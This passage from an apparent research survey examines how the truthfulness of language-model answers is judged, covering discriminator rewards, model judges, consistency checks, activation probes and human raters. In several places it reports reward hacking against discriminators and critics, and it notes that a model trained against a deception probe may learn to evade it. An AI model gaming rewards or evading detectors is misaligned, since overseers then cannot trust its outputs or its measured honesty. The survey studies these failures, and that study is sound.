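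The idea returned in 2025 with a narrower job. By then developers had strong pretrained models and reinforcement learning methods that could cope with noisy estimates, so they could use the discriminator's score simply as a reward. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, apply this to distillation, which trains a smaller student model to imitate a larger teacher. Their teacher was GPT-5-Chat, whose text they could collect but whose internal probabilities they could not see. Training had two stages:

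1. The student practised on the teacher's answers to about 200,000 prompts, while the discriminator learned to score the teacher's answer above the student's answer to the same prompt.
2. The student wrote eight answers per prompt, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The discriminator went on learning from the new answers.

When Chi and colleagues stopped updating the discriminator, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words). They saw no reward hacking over the whole run when they kept updating it. This rules out crude reward hacking, but answer length would not reveal a rise in plausible falsehoods.

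An adversarially trained student with 14 billion parameters scored 52.1 with GPT-4o as the judge, compared with 50.6 after plain imitation and 51.7 for the teacher. Human annotators also preferred the adversarially trained models in most comparisons. However, GPT-4o gave one overall score for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, so the gain doesn't show whether accuracy improved. The student's answers to the main test prompts also averaged 439 tokens, against 329 for the teacher, and the extra detail may have raised its score.

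Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, work out what the ideal reward is in this setting. It is the logarithm of the teacher's probability of giving an answer divided by the student's, plus a constant for each prompt. This is the earlier formula in another form, because log(D/(1 − D)) is the same log ratio. The consequences can be odd even when the teacher is usually right. Suppose the teacher answers a question correctly 90% of the time, and the student is less knowledgeable but more cautious:

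| Answer | Teacher | Student | Ideal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| False | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| "I don't know" | 0.02 | 0.36 | −2.89 |

The false answer gets the highest reward because the student gives it only half as often as the teacher does. Abstention gets by far the lowest. A student that matched this teacher would be correct more often, but it would also give false answers twice as often as before and hardly ever abstain.

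The reward also shifts whenever the student changes. For example, Ma and colleagues describe a student that switches abruptly from hallucinating to refusing unhelpfully. A discriminator trained only on fresh answers then sees few hallucinations, though the student may well produce them again. To address this, they fill half of each training batch with earlier comparisons, which raised scores on chat benchmarks by 1 to 2 percentage points over training on fresh answers alone.

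### When the reference answers are correct

If the reference answers are reliably correct, distinguishing them from the model's answers can come close to distinguishing true answers from false ones. Mathematics is a good test because researchers can withhold the answer check during training and then use it to see what the model has learned.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, train one language model in two roles, a policy and a critic. The policy answers questions. The critic sees an expert's answer next to the policy's and has to pick the expert's or declare a tie. The policy earns a reward when the critic picks its answer, and a smaller one for a tie. On puzzles where four whole numbers must be combined to make 24, a small model trained this way solved 54.4%, close to the 57.7% it reached when a program checked its answers during training. Training it only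 to imitate the expert answers gave 40.7%. On harder mathematics, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 57.5%, against 66.2% with the checking program and 49.3% for the best alternative without one.

So the critic's verdicts were informative about correctness, probably because a short mathematical answer leaves little room for style. If the expert's answer is 17 and the policy's is 19, the critic compares two answers that differ only in content.

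The policy could still exploit the critic. Cai and colleagues observed the policy cycling through a fixed set of tricks as the critic lost the ability to recognise the older ones. Like Ma and colleagues, they dealt with this by mixing in past answers. Without those answers, a smaller model's accuracy on the harder mathematics fell from 41.3% to 35.4%.

Longer texts contain more cues besides correctness that a discriminator can use. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, score whole chains of reasoning. They argue that labelling all expert reasoning as good and all model reasoning as bad would teach the discriminator to recognise style. They instead label model reasoning as good if its final answer agrees with the expert's, and expert reasoning as bad once they have inserted errors into it.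 Both classes then contain reasoning from experts and from the model, so authorship is a much weaker clue to the label.

The resulting discriminator responds to errors. Researchers changed a single number or operation in a correct solution and looked for where the discriminator's score fell most sharply. For the best of three models scored at every token, this drop was within seven tokens of the error 81% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The inserted errors were artificial, as were many of those used in training, so natural mistakes may be harder to locate.

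Training with the discriminator as a reward beat plain imitation in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, counting the best way of applying the score for each. On school mathematics, one model reached 85.8% when the discriminator scored only the end of each solution, but 38.4% when it scored every token. Fanconi and colleagues also report runs in which the reward rose without any lasting gain in accuracy, which amounts to reward hacking.

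Their relabelling depends on a final answer that a program can compare with the expert's. Biographies and medical explanations have no such answer, and for these a discriminator can learn style much more easily than facts. The teacher's tone, layout and typical length recur in all 200,000 answers that Chi and colleagues collected, while a given date of birth may occur in only one. Their discriminator also starts as a copy of the student, so it initially has no more factual knowledge than the student, and it scores each answer without access to the teacher's. Unless it has learned the right date in training, it has little basis for marking down a wrong one. Chi and colleagues credit their method with capturing the teacher's "global stylistic characteristics". Giving the discriminator the teacher's answer would let it compare the two dates, but it would then have to distinguish contradictions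 from harmless differences in what the two answers include.

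## Language models and internal probes as judges of truth

Large language models learn many facts in pretraining, so developers often use one to judge whether an answer is true. They can ask the model directly, check whether it gives the same answer each time, or read its activations with a probe. All three methods can fail where the model's knowledge is missing or wrong.

### Asking a model for a verdict

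TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark of questions that many people answer with a misconception, introduced an early judge of this kind to grade models' answers cheaply. The judge was a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on answers that people had labelled true or false, and its labels for other models' answers agreed closely with human ones. But it had trained on answers to the same questions, so this agreement is little evidence of how well it would judge answers to different questions.

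Most model judges now need no special training. A developer writes a prompt with the question, the answer and some grading rules, and a general-purpose model gives a verdict, often after writing out its reasoning. The verdict can change from run to run, so Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) took the majority verdict from five runs in *No Free Labels*. When a judge had to choose between two answers, they also ran each pair in both orders, because some judges favour whichever answer comes first. If the choice changed with the order, they recorded a tie.

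Researchers then compare the judge's verdicts with those of human raters on a sample. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests models on questions about statutes, gives the full comparison for GPT-4o's answers. The human raters had the official answer and the relevant documents.

| Share of all answers | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

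The judge and the people agreed on 88.3% of answers, but much of that agreement could be expected by chance because both accepted most answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected if both had given verdicts at random, at the same overall rates. Here c is 0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280, or about 0.55, so kappa is about 0.74. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The table also shows that the judge accepted only 3% of the wrong answers but rejected 15% of the right ones, such as answers that were accurate but lacked detail.

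If the prompt contains the correct answer, a language model judge only has to compare the response with that answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) used such a prompt, and a human annotator agreed with the judge on 98% of responses to questions with a single right answer. Without a reference answer, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 model judges this way, showing them one response at a time. Their ratings varied between runs and clustered near the top of the scale, since most responses look good when there is nothing to compare them with.

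### Grading questions the judge cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues tested whether a judge can grade answers to questions it would get wrong itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each, and the researchers added 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning from an older benchmark. Six models answered all 200. Human annotators marked an answer as wrong if any part of it was wrong, and the researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges.

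The table gives kappa between three of these judges and the human annotators. Each judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair.

| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
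| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

On questions that GPT-4o answered incorrectly itself, its kappa as a judge rose from 0.30 to 0.83 when it had an expert's answer for reference. This suggests that it mainly lacked the correct answer, although these questions are probably also harder, and answers to hard questions may be harder for anyone to grade. Using its own answer as the reference made its judgments worse, because it then compared both candidate answers with a false one.

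A reference therefore helps only if it is correct. Krumdick and colleagues edited the experts' answers to make them wrong while keeping their style. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' overall kappa was 0.21 with these wrong references and 0.46 with no reference. Answers written by GPT-4o and checked by people worked almost as well as the experts' own (0.61 against 0.69). The checking matters because 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the older benchmark were wrong or rested on faulty reasoning. The judges were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves.

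In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) reduced differences in style as far as they could by pairing correct and incorrect answers from the same model. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it got right only some of the time, which gave 350 pairs. A judge saw each pair in both orders and got no credit if it contradicted itself.

With a simple prompt, GPT-4o picked the correct answer in 50.9% of pairs, which Tan and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. That description is a little harsh, because GPT-4o judged each pair in both orders, and independent random guesses would be right both times in only 25% of pairs. Prompting GPT-4o to work out its own answer first raised its score to 56.6%. With the same prompt, the reasoning model o3-mini reached 80.9% at its highest effort setting.

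The extra reasoning helped much less on knowledge questions than on reasoning problems. Between its lowest and highest settings, o3-mini improved from 69.4% to 89.8% on reasoning problems, but only from 63.0% to 67.5% on knowledge questions, which came from college-level exams in subjects such as law and chemistry. A judge can find a faulty step in an argument by working through it again, but it can't deduce an arbitrary fact it never learned.

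Tan and colleagues also had four models answer the questions themselves. Overall, GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. The two rates differed more within individual subjects, and checking an answer was not always easier than producing one. Claude solved 88.1% of the coding problems but judged only 64.3% of the coding pairs correctly, whereas GPT-4o solved 58.9% of the mathematics problems and judged 75.0% of the mathematics pairs correctly.

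Both experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025. Stronger models should be better judges because they can answer more of the questions themselves, but the answers that most need checking often come from a new model at least as capable as any available judge. One remedy is to have people label a small sample, estimate the judge's bias from it, and correct a much larger set of verdicts. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* shows that no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades.

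### Missing sources and shared errors

More recent work suggests that the information a judge is given can matter more than which model is used as the judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages, one of which gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, but replied that they did not contain the answer. On its own, this reply looks like a sensible abstention, and a judge given only the reply found no fault with it in three runs. The same judge flagged the error when it was also given the passages.

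The scores here are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items passed, so guessing scores 0.5. On one collection of claims, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source text and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but the worst judge with the source scored higher than the best one without it. The labels record whether a source supports a claim, so the result concerns faithfulness to the source more directly than truth.

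With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text. A correct reference answer helped with questions that have a single answer. For news articles, where many different summaries can be accurate, adding a reference summary alongside the article removed most of the benefit of having the article.

Kumar and colleagues also returned the judge's criticisms to the model that wrote the output and let it revise. In one test, the output had to meet a list of requirements that the judge could not see. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70% after revision. Telling the model to revise without giving it any criticism raised the share to 87%, and giving it an exact list of the failures raised it to 90%. Answers to factual questions also got worse after revision when the judge saw the question but not the source. A poorly informed judge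 can therefore make a model's outputs worse when the model revises in response to its criticisms, even without any training.

Judges built on the newest models still make mistakes. *ShellBench* (2026) used GPT-6.1 Sol to grade everyday tasks done by AI agents and compared 278 of its decisions with human verdicts. The judge and the humans agreed in 89.9% of cases, with a kappa of 0.75. The judge passed 12 of the 76 items that people failed, a false acceptance rate of 16%, and failed 16 of the 202 that people passed. These rates may not hold for the whole benchmark, because the researchers chose the sample partly by the judge's own verdicts. They also may not carry over to judging truth, since the judge assessed whether an agent had met a criterion.

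Developers sometimes combine several judges to cancel out their mistakes, which works only if the judges make different ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 cases in which one automated judge had misgraded answers from a health benchmark. Three language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Across the study's datasets, the middle verdict of the three was never more accurate than the best single judge, though the researchers picked that judge after seeing the results.

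### Finding the wrong words

A judge can give the right verdict for the wrong reason. Suppose a 300-word article contains one wrong year, and a judge rejects it because it mistakes a correct name for an error. A yes-or-no test would count this as a success, but a test that requires the judge to mark the incorrect words would record a missed error and a false alarm.

Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, used the stricter kind of test at the Japanese newspaper publisher Nikkei. They studied 234 published corrections to see what journalists get wrong, then introduced similar errors into other articles by replacing names, dates, quantities and other words. The test set had 1,100 altered texts and 100 unaltered ones, so a judge that always answered "contains an error" would have been right about 90% of the time without identifying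 any errors.

Iwamoto and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to mark the wrong words in text, with six examples in its prompt and no outside sources. Of the words it marked, 78.7% were in fact wrong, but it found only 38.8% of all the wrong words. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 52%. In a separate test, the model had to copy out whole sentences containing errors, and its F1 was 43.8%. The study did not ask for a yes-or-no verdict, so it does not show how much higher a model would score on that easier task.

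GPT-5.4 did best on errors that contradicted the surrounding text and much worse on those that required knowledge of the world. It was also fairly good at catching wrong units and misplaced zeros, which often produce absurd claims. For example, a reader can tell that 635 grams must be wrong for the heaviest person ever without knowing the record. Iwamoto and colleagues found almost no errors of this kind in two collections of model hallucinations. A typical error in those collections replaced one name with another of the same type, such as one former Japanese prime minister with another. The result still reads well, so these errors are closer to the ones on which GPT-5.4 did worse.

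On 147 real errors from the newspaper's corrections, GPT-5.4's word-level F1 fell to 16.9%. Iwamoto and colleagues suggest that real errors depend more on unstated background and follow more complex patterns than errors made by replacing a word. Writers and editors had also missed all of these errors before publication, so the sample probably excludes the errors that are easiest to spot.

### Asking the same question again

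A model that is guessing may give a different answer each time it is asked. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. A consistency check treats this variation as a sign of error. It needs neither a reference answer nor access to the model's internals.

The check has to ignore differences in wording, because "Canberra" and "the capital is Canberra" are the same answer. Semantic entropy does this by measuring how widely the answers vary in meaning:

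1. Ask the model the same question several times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Another language model usually decides this.
3. Calculate the share p of answers in each group.
4. Add up −p · ln p over all the groups. The result is 0 if every answer means the same and rises as the answers spread over more groups.
5. Flag the answer as a likely hallucination if the result exceeds a chosen cut-off.

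Here are four invented sets of ten answers:

| Question | Answers grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Canberra 10 | 0 | True |
| Capital of Australia, asked of a weaker model | Sydney 10 | 0 | False |
| Year of a minor treaty | 1842 six times, 1843 four times | 0.67 | True |
| Birthday of a little-known person | 3 July four times, 15 June three times, 1 January three times | 1.09 | False |

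A cut-off of 0.9 would correctly flag the birthday and accept the treaty, but no cut-off can separate the first two rows. The score depends only on the shares of the groups, so a falsehood that the model repeats every time gets the same score as a fact that it repeats every time. Popular misconceptions are likely to be repeated this consistently, because they may appear thousands of times in the model's training data. The same is likely for the false claims to which, on Guo and Li's analysis, a model with limited memory assigns as much confidence as it does to facts.

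Long answers are harder to compare because they contain many claims. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check them one fact at a time. One example is the sentence "Argentina won the World Cup in the years, 1978, 1986 and 2006." A program picks out the key facts, such as the country and the years, and a small model writes a question for each fact, with that fact as the answer. A language model then answers the questions without seeing the original text. It gives the years as 1978, 1986 and 2022, so the check flags the original years as inconsistent.

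Facts that pass go through a second test, which compares the probabilities of the five most likely tokens when the model regenerates the fact. If these probabilities are nearly equal, the model was close to guessing, and the method flags the fact. A sentence's score is the average score of its facts.

Gupta and colleagues compared methods by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a detector finds most hallucinations with few false alarms. On three sets of questions, their method scored between 0.66 and 0.84 and ranked first or second on each, while calling the model fewer times than methods that sample many answers. On biographies written by GPT-3, it scored about 0.86, while a method that compares each sentence with newly sampled texts scored 0.92. Guessing gets a score equal to the share of hallucinated items, so scores from different datasets are not comparable.

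Asking about each fact separately can expose an error made in the middle of a long answer. But if the model consistently gets a fact wrong, it will repeat the error when asked again. A different model can answer the questions instead, but that helps only if it does not make the same mistake.

### Reading a model's activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe takes these activations as input. They carry the information the model uses to choose its next words, and they might also show uncertainty about an answer, or a conflict between the answer and something the model has learned, even if the wording is confident.

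To fit a simple probe, researchers collect a model's answers and label each one as hallucinated or not. They record the activations h at one layer, often at the last token of the answer, and calculate

probability of hallucination = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, w·h is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. Logistic regression fits w and b so that the result is close to 1 for hallucinated answers and close to 0 for the others. The language model does not change. The researchers then test the probe on answers left out of the fitting.

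A probe will use any pattern in the activations that predicts the labels, even one unrelated to truth. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in RAGTruth, a widely used collection of labelled model outputs from three tasks: answering questions from given passages, summarising, and writing prose from structured data. Annotators found hallucinations in 86% of the texts that Llama-2 7B wrote from structured data, but in only 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries.

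Dubanowska and colleagues built a deliberately naive classifier that flagged all texts written from structured data and no others. It reached an AUROC of 0.71 without examining the answers, while the published detectors they compared it with scored between 0.70 and 0.75. They also confirmed that a probe could identify the task from activations, distinguishing prompts that contained structured data from those that didn't with an AUROC of 1.0.

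The next table gives AUROC for the naive classifier and three detectors on Llama-2 7B. ReDeEP compares how much the model draws on the supplied text with how much it adds from memory. SAPLMA is an earlier classifier trained on activations. The last row gives results for a simple probe of the kind described above. SQuAD is a set of reading-comprehension questions that the researchers did not use to fit or tune the detectors.

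| Detector | RAGTruth, all tasks | Question answering only | Structured data only | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task type alone | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Simple probe | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

The simple probe still did better than chance within a single task, where it couldn't use the type of task as a clue. So the activations it read contained some information about errors in data like its training set. That advantage disappeared on SQuAD, even though SQuAD also consists of questions about a passage. Dubanowska and colleagues saw similar drops when they trained a detector on one RAGTruth task and tested it on another, though a few combinations stayed above chance.

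They also cite Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance when they negated the test sentences. The classifier may have learned something like "true and contains no negation", which matches "true" only for sentences without negation. Grover had similar trouble with changed negations, although SAPLMA takes a model's activations as input instead of its text.

These experiments used relatively small models and mostly tested answers that were supposed to follow a supplied text, so they do not rule out a probe that can detect falsehood. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend narrower targets, such as whether a model knows the person or thing a question is about. A model's activations cannot contain a birthday that never appeared in its training data, but they may still show that the model is guessing. They also recommend comparing every new detector with a naive classifier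 and a simple probe, and testing it on a dataset it was not tuned on.

A policy trained with RLHF can also produce outputs unlike those a probe was trained on. Wen and colleagues found that a probe that could detect deliberately planted deception did not work on the misleading answers their policy had learned to give. If developers use a detector's score as a training reward, the model may become more honest, or it may learn to evade the detector.

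## What human raters notice, miss and prefer

Researchers train probes and reward models on human verdicts and check model judges against other human verdicts, so all three can miss errors that people overlook. A person may accept a false answer because they don't know enough to recognise the error, didn't check for one, or don't mind it.

A rating alone does not show why a rater accepted a false answer, but an experiment can rule out some causes. If a rater misses an error despite having the correct information on the screen, missing knowledge is not the reason. If people choose an answer that researchers have announced is false, difficulty detecting errors cannot explain the choice, provided they read the announcement.

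### How many factual errors crowdworkers find

In their experiment on assertive text, Hosking and colleagues had five models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They varied the style with instructions that raters could not see. One told the model to answer cautiously, as if it did not know the topic, and another told it to answer authoritatively and persuasively. Of the other two, one asked for simple language and one for complex language. A fifth set of outputs had no added instruction.

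Separate groups of crowdworkers marked errors, scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and rated tone and complexity. The researchers instructed those marking factual errors to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully labelled 300 of the 1,500 outputs themselves. The table shows the share of outputs with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers | First figure as a share of the second |
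|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they found only about a fifth of the faulty outputs written in the models' usual style and fewer than a tenth of the assertive ones. They counted the most errors in the cautious text and the fewest in the assertive text, but the researchers found that the assertive text was the least accurate of the three styles, with about twice as many faulty outputs as the cautious text. A developer who used the crowdworkers' marks to choose the most accurate style would therefore have chosen the assertive one.

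The cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers labelled 300 outputs from five versions, so each of their percentages is based on about 60 outputs, and 24.6% and 12.5% correspond to roughly 14 and 6 faulty ones. Chance could explain part of that difference, but hardly the gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers. The researchers acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

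The crowdworkers had little time for research. They earned 60 pence for checking two outputs, and median pay was above £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time they had to read the request and both outputs and look for seven kinds of error.

Crowdworkers missed some errors that a rater can find by comparing the output with the request. They marked 5.0% of the ordinary outputs as misreporting the request, while the researchers marked 15.2%. For assertive outputs, the figures were 2.6% and 19.3%. Since finding these errors takes no outside knowledge, the crowdworkers more likely missed them through lack of effort or attention.

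Combining several raters' verdicts does not necessarily catch more errors. In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues collected four verdicts on each output and took the majority view, counting a tie as half. If each rater independently notices 30% of errors, at least three of the four will notice a given error only 8% of the time, and exactly two will notice it 26% of the time. The vote then catches about 22% of errors, fewer than a single rater would. Majority voting reduces misses only if each rater notices an error more than half the time.

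Agreement between raters doesn't show that they are right, because they can all overlook the same error. On a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, which the researchers call good.

### Assertive wording as a clue

People often hedge when they are unsure, so their tone can indicate how certain they are. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether tone is equally informative in a language model's output. The researchers had GPT-4 judge political statements that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated, then compared the wording of its explanations with an estimate of its internal certainty.

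In a study by Ghafouri and colleagues, people's ratings of how assertive a model's explanations sounded correlated strongly with an automatic assertiveness score, but only weakly with the model's certainty. When the model's certainty was low, its explanations were still too assertive. There was also a large mismatch between assertive wording and accuracy. People can therefore recognise assertive wording well and still learn little from it about whether an answer is correct.

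An assertive tone can mislead raters as well as distract them. A rater with three minutes and no expertise needs some shortcut, and trusting assertive text is a natural one. If a model writes assertively whether or not it is right, raters who use this shortcut will give its false answers as much credit as its true ones.

### Errors planted in ordinary answers

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted the errors themselves, so they knew which answers were wrong. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions. The versions differed in length, in the number and severity of factual errors, and in spelling and grammar. The researchers edited by hand any version that lacked its intended faults. They left out coding and mathematics questions, which would have required special expertise.

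A group of 377 crowdworkers compared the answers in pairs, choosing the better one or declaring a tie. Twenty other raters compared a sample of 200 pairs. The paper calls these raters experts because they had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but they were not specialists in the questions' subjects.

Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess. Every version starts at about 1,000 points, and gains or loses points after each comparison. Version A should then score, on average,

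1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

against version B, where R_A and R_B are their ratings, a win counts as 1 and a tie as half. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%. These are some of the ratings for overall quality:

| Version | Approximate length | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, with grammatical mistakes | 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
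| Several major factual errors | 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct | 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors | 50 words | 937 | 832 |

Among the longer answers, these ratings give the correct version an expected score of 59% against the version with major errors when crowdworkers judge, and 83% when experts do. The crowdworkers rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones, while the experts did the opposite. The crowdworkers also rated answers with major factual errors about the same as answers with bad grammar.

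Overall ratings don't show whether the crowdworkers missed the errors or cared more about length, so Wu and Aji had raters judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy, short correct answers scored 963 points with the crowdworkers and short answers with several major errors scored 955, a gap so small that raters would be expected to choose each about equally often. Long correct answers scored 1056 for accuracy, 93 points more than short correct ones, although neither contained factual errors. The crowdworkers' judgments of accuracy depended far more on length than on the planted errors.

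Indifference to accuracy doesn't explain this result well, because a rater who doesn't value accuracy could still have reported whether an answer was accurate. Raters also probably knew enough to recognise many of the errors. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, which most adults can recognise as bad advice without looking anything up. Some of the minor errors were harder to recognise, such as the invented name of a meditation teacher.

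The remaining explanation is a lack of effort or attention among the crowdworkers. The interface let them submit a choice after 20 seconds, while the experts took about two minutes per comparison. This extra care probably explains part of the experts' better results, though the two groups also differed in education. The experts' ratings are less precise, because each version appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons.

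### Checking a text against its source

A rater needs little outside knowledge to check a summary against an article, because the article contains all the necessary information. Two studies from 2025 found that people still miss many errors and report errors that aren't there.

Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, re-examined 500 summaries that annotators for an earlier dataset had labelled as consistent with their source. A language model proposed possible errors, with instructions to suggest too many rather than too few, and the researchers checked each one. They found real inconsistencies in 128 summaries, confirmed 284 as consistent, and dropped the remaining 88 because they could not settle whether a suggested error was real. The earlier annotators had mislabelled 31% of the 412 summaries that the researchers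 could classify.

Annotators had also missed errors in summaries they had correctly labelled inconsistent. One summary of a darts final called the losing player Australian, a detail the article did not mention. The annotator had noticed another unsupported detail in the same sentence but did not list this one. Across the whole collection, the check raised the number of recorded errors from 1,627 to 2,131.

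A reader might well accept such a detail, since it could be true and does no obvious harm. For some of the 128 summaries, the first annotators may therefore have applied a looser standard rather than been careless. The people doing the second check also saw suggested errors, which may have made them more inclined to find those errors. However, two researchers who labelled the same 150 examples agreed on 88% of them.

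In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) studied short advertising lines that a model had written from hotel descriptions. They asked 124 crowdworkers to mark any words that the description did not support. Each person checked ten lines, two of which contained deliberate, conspicuous errors to test attention. One of these two lines advertised views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Only 24% of the crowdworkers passed the attention checks, even though passing earned a bonus. The researchers also tested language models as judges, and two of them passed the check they were given.

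The crowdworkers' most common mistake was marking too much. Specialists at the travel company Trivago reviewed 60 of the marks and found that 32 did not concern an error. The problem was worse for long hotel descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that people who could not quickly find a detail in the description marked it as unsupported, despite advice to use the browser's search function.

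Low effort therefore does not always make raters lenient. It led Hosking's crowdworkers to miss errors and the crowdworkers here to raise false alarms, perhaps because the tasks differed. Marking nothing is the quickest way to finish a checklist of errors, but a person asked to highlight unsupported words may think a blank answer looks lazy.

Two groups of crowdworkers marked the same hotel texts, and their marks overlapped little, with an F1 score between 0.28 and 0.34 even when any shared word counted as agreement. Combining enough labels tends to cancel out mistakes this scattered, but not raters' shared tendency to trust assertive text.

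### What people reward in an overall score

In most RLHF comparisons, raters choose the better output and decide for themselves what "better" means. When Hosking and colleagues analysed scores given this way, they found that factual errors lowered the scores only a little. The raters may have missed the errors, not minded them, or not looked for them because nobody had asked them to.

The people who had marked errors also gave overall scores, and their scores were more closely related to nearly every kind of error than the scores of people who had not seen the list. Hosking and colleagues conclude that looking for specific errors makes people give them more weight. Part of the difference may arise because the first group gave both the scores and the marks. Someone who wrongly believes that an answer is false will mark it as false and also score it lower, which strengthens the relationship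 even if they give errors no extra weight.

Assertiveness, by contrast, correlated strongly with quality scores, at 0.68, and complex language correlated at 0.53. The cautious outputs got the lowest scores, partly because the instruction to be cautious had raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers point out that a good answer may also sound more assertive, so the correlation does not show that tone caused the higher scores. The wording of the question may also have strengthened the correlation. Raters saw the scale under the heading "Persuasiveness" and rated how assertive and persuasive each output was, and people are likely to find a better answer more persuasive.

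The relationship between assertiveness and quality varied between models. At a given level of quality, outputs from Cohere's 52-billion-parameter Command model sounded less assertive than those from Meta's Llama 2. A model can therefore earn good scores from people without sounding especially assertive.

*DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that raters are indifferent to false statements. The researchers analysed OpenAI's dataset of human comparisons between summaries. They used GPT-4 to split each summary into single facts, check those facts against the original text, and judge qualities such as fluency and purpose. They then estimated how strongly raters favoured each characteristic from how often raters preferred summaries that had it. The most favoured characteristics varied between tasks, but the least favoured were much the same throughout: excessive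 brevity, material off the main point, and invented facts.

This method cannot isolate the effect of invented facts, because it treats every characteristic of the winning summary as having beaten every characteristic of the loser. If a short summary with an invented fact loses to a longer accurate one, the method counts the loss against both brevity and invented facts. Also, GPT-4 did the fact-checking and would have missed some errors. Still, the result fits the view that people penalise false statements they can see.

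### Length and public rankings

Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena have ranked models by people's choices between two answers, so these preferences can affect a model's rank. The ratings from Wu and Aji allow a rough comparison of the effects of length and accuracy. Crowdworkers rated a correct answer of about 100 words 121 points higher than one of about 50 words, which predicts a score of 67% for the longer answer against the shorter one. Correcting major errors in the longer answer added 66 points, which predicts a score of 59% against the uncorrected version. If these raters decided a leaderboard, lengthening a model's short, accurate answers would raise its rating more than correcting major errors in long ones.

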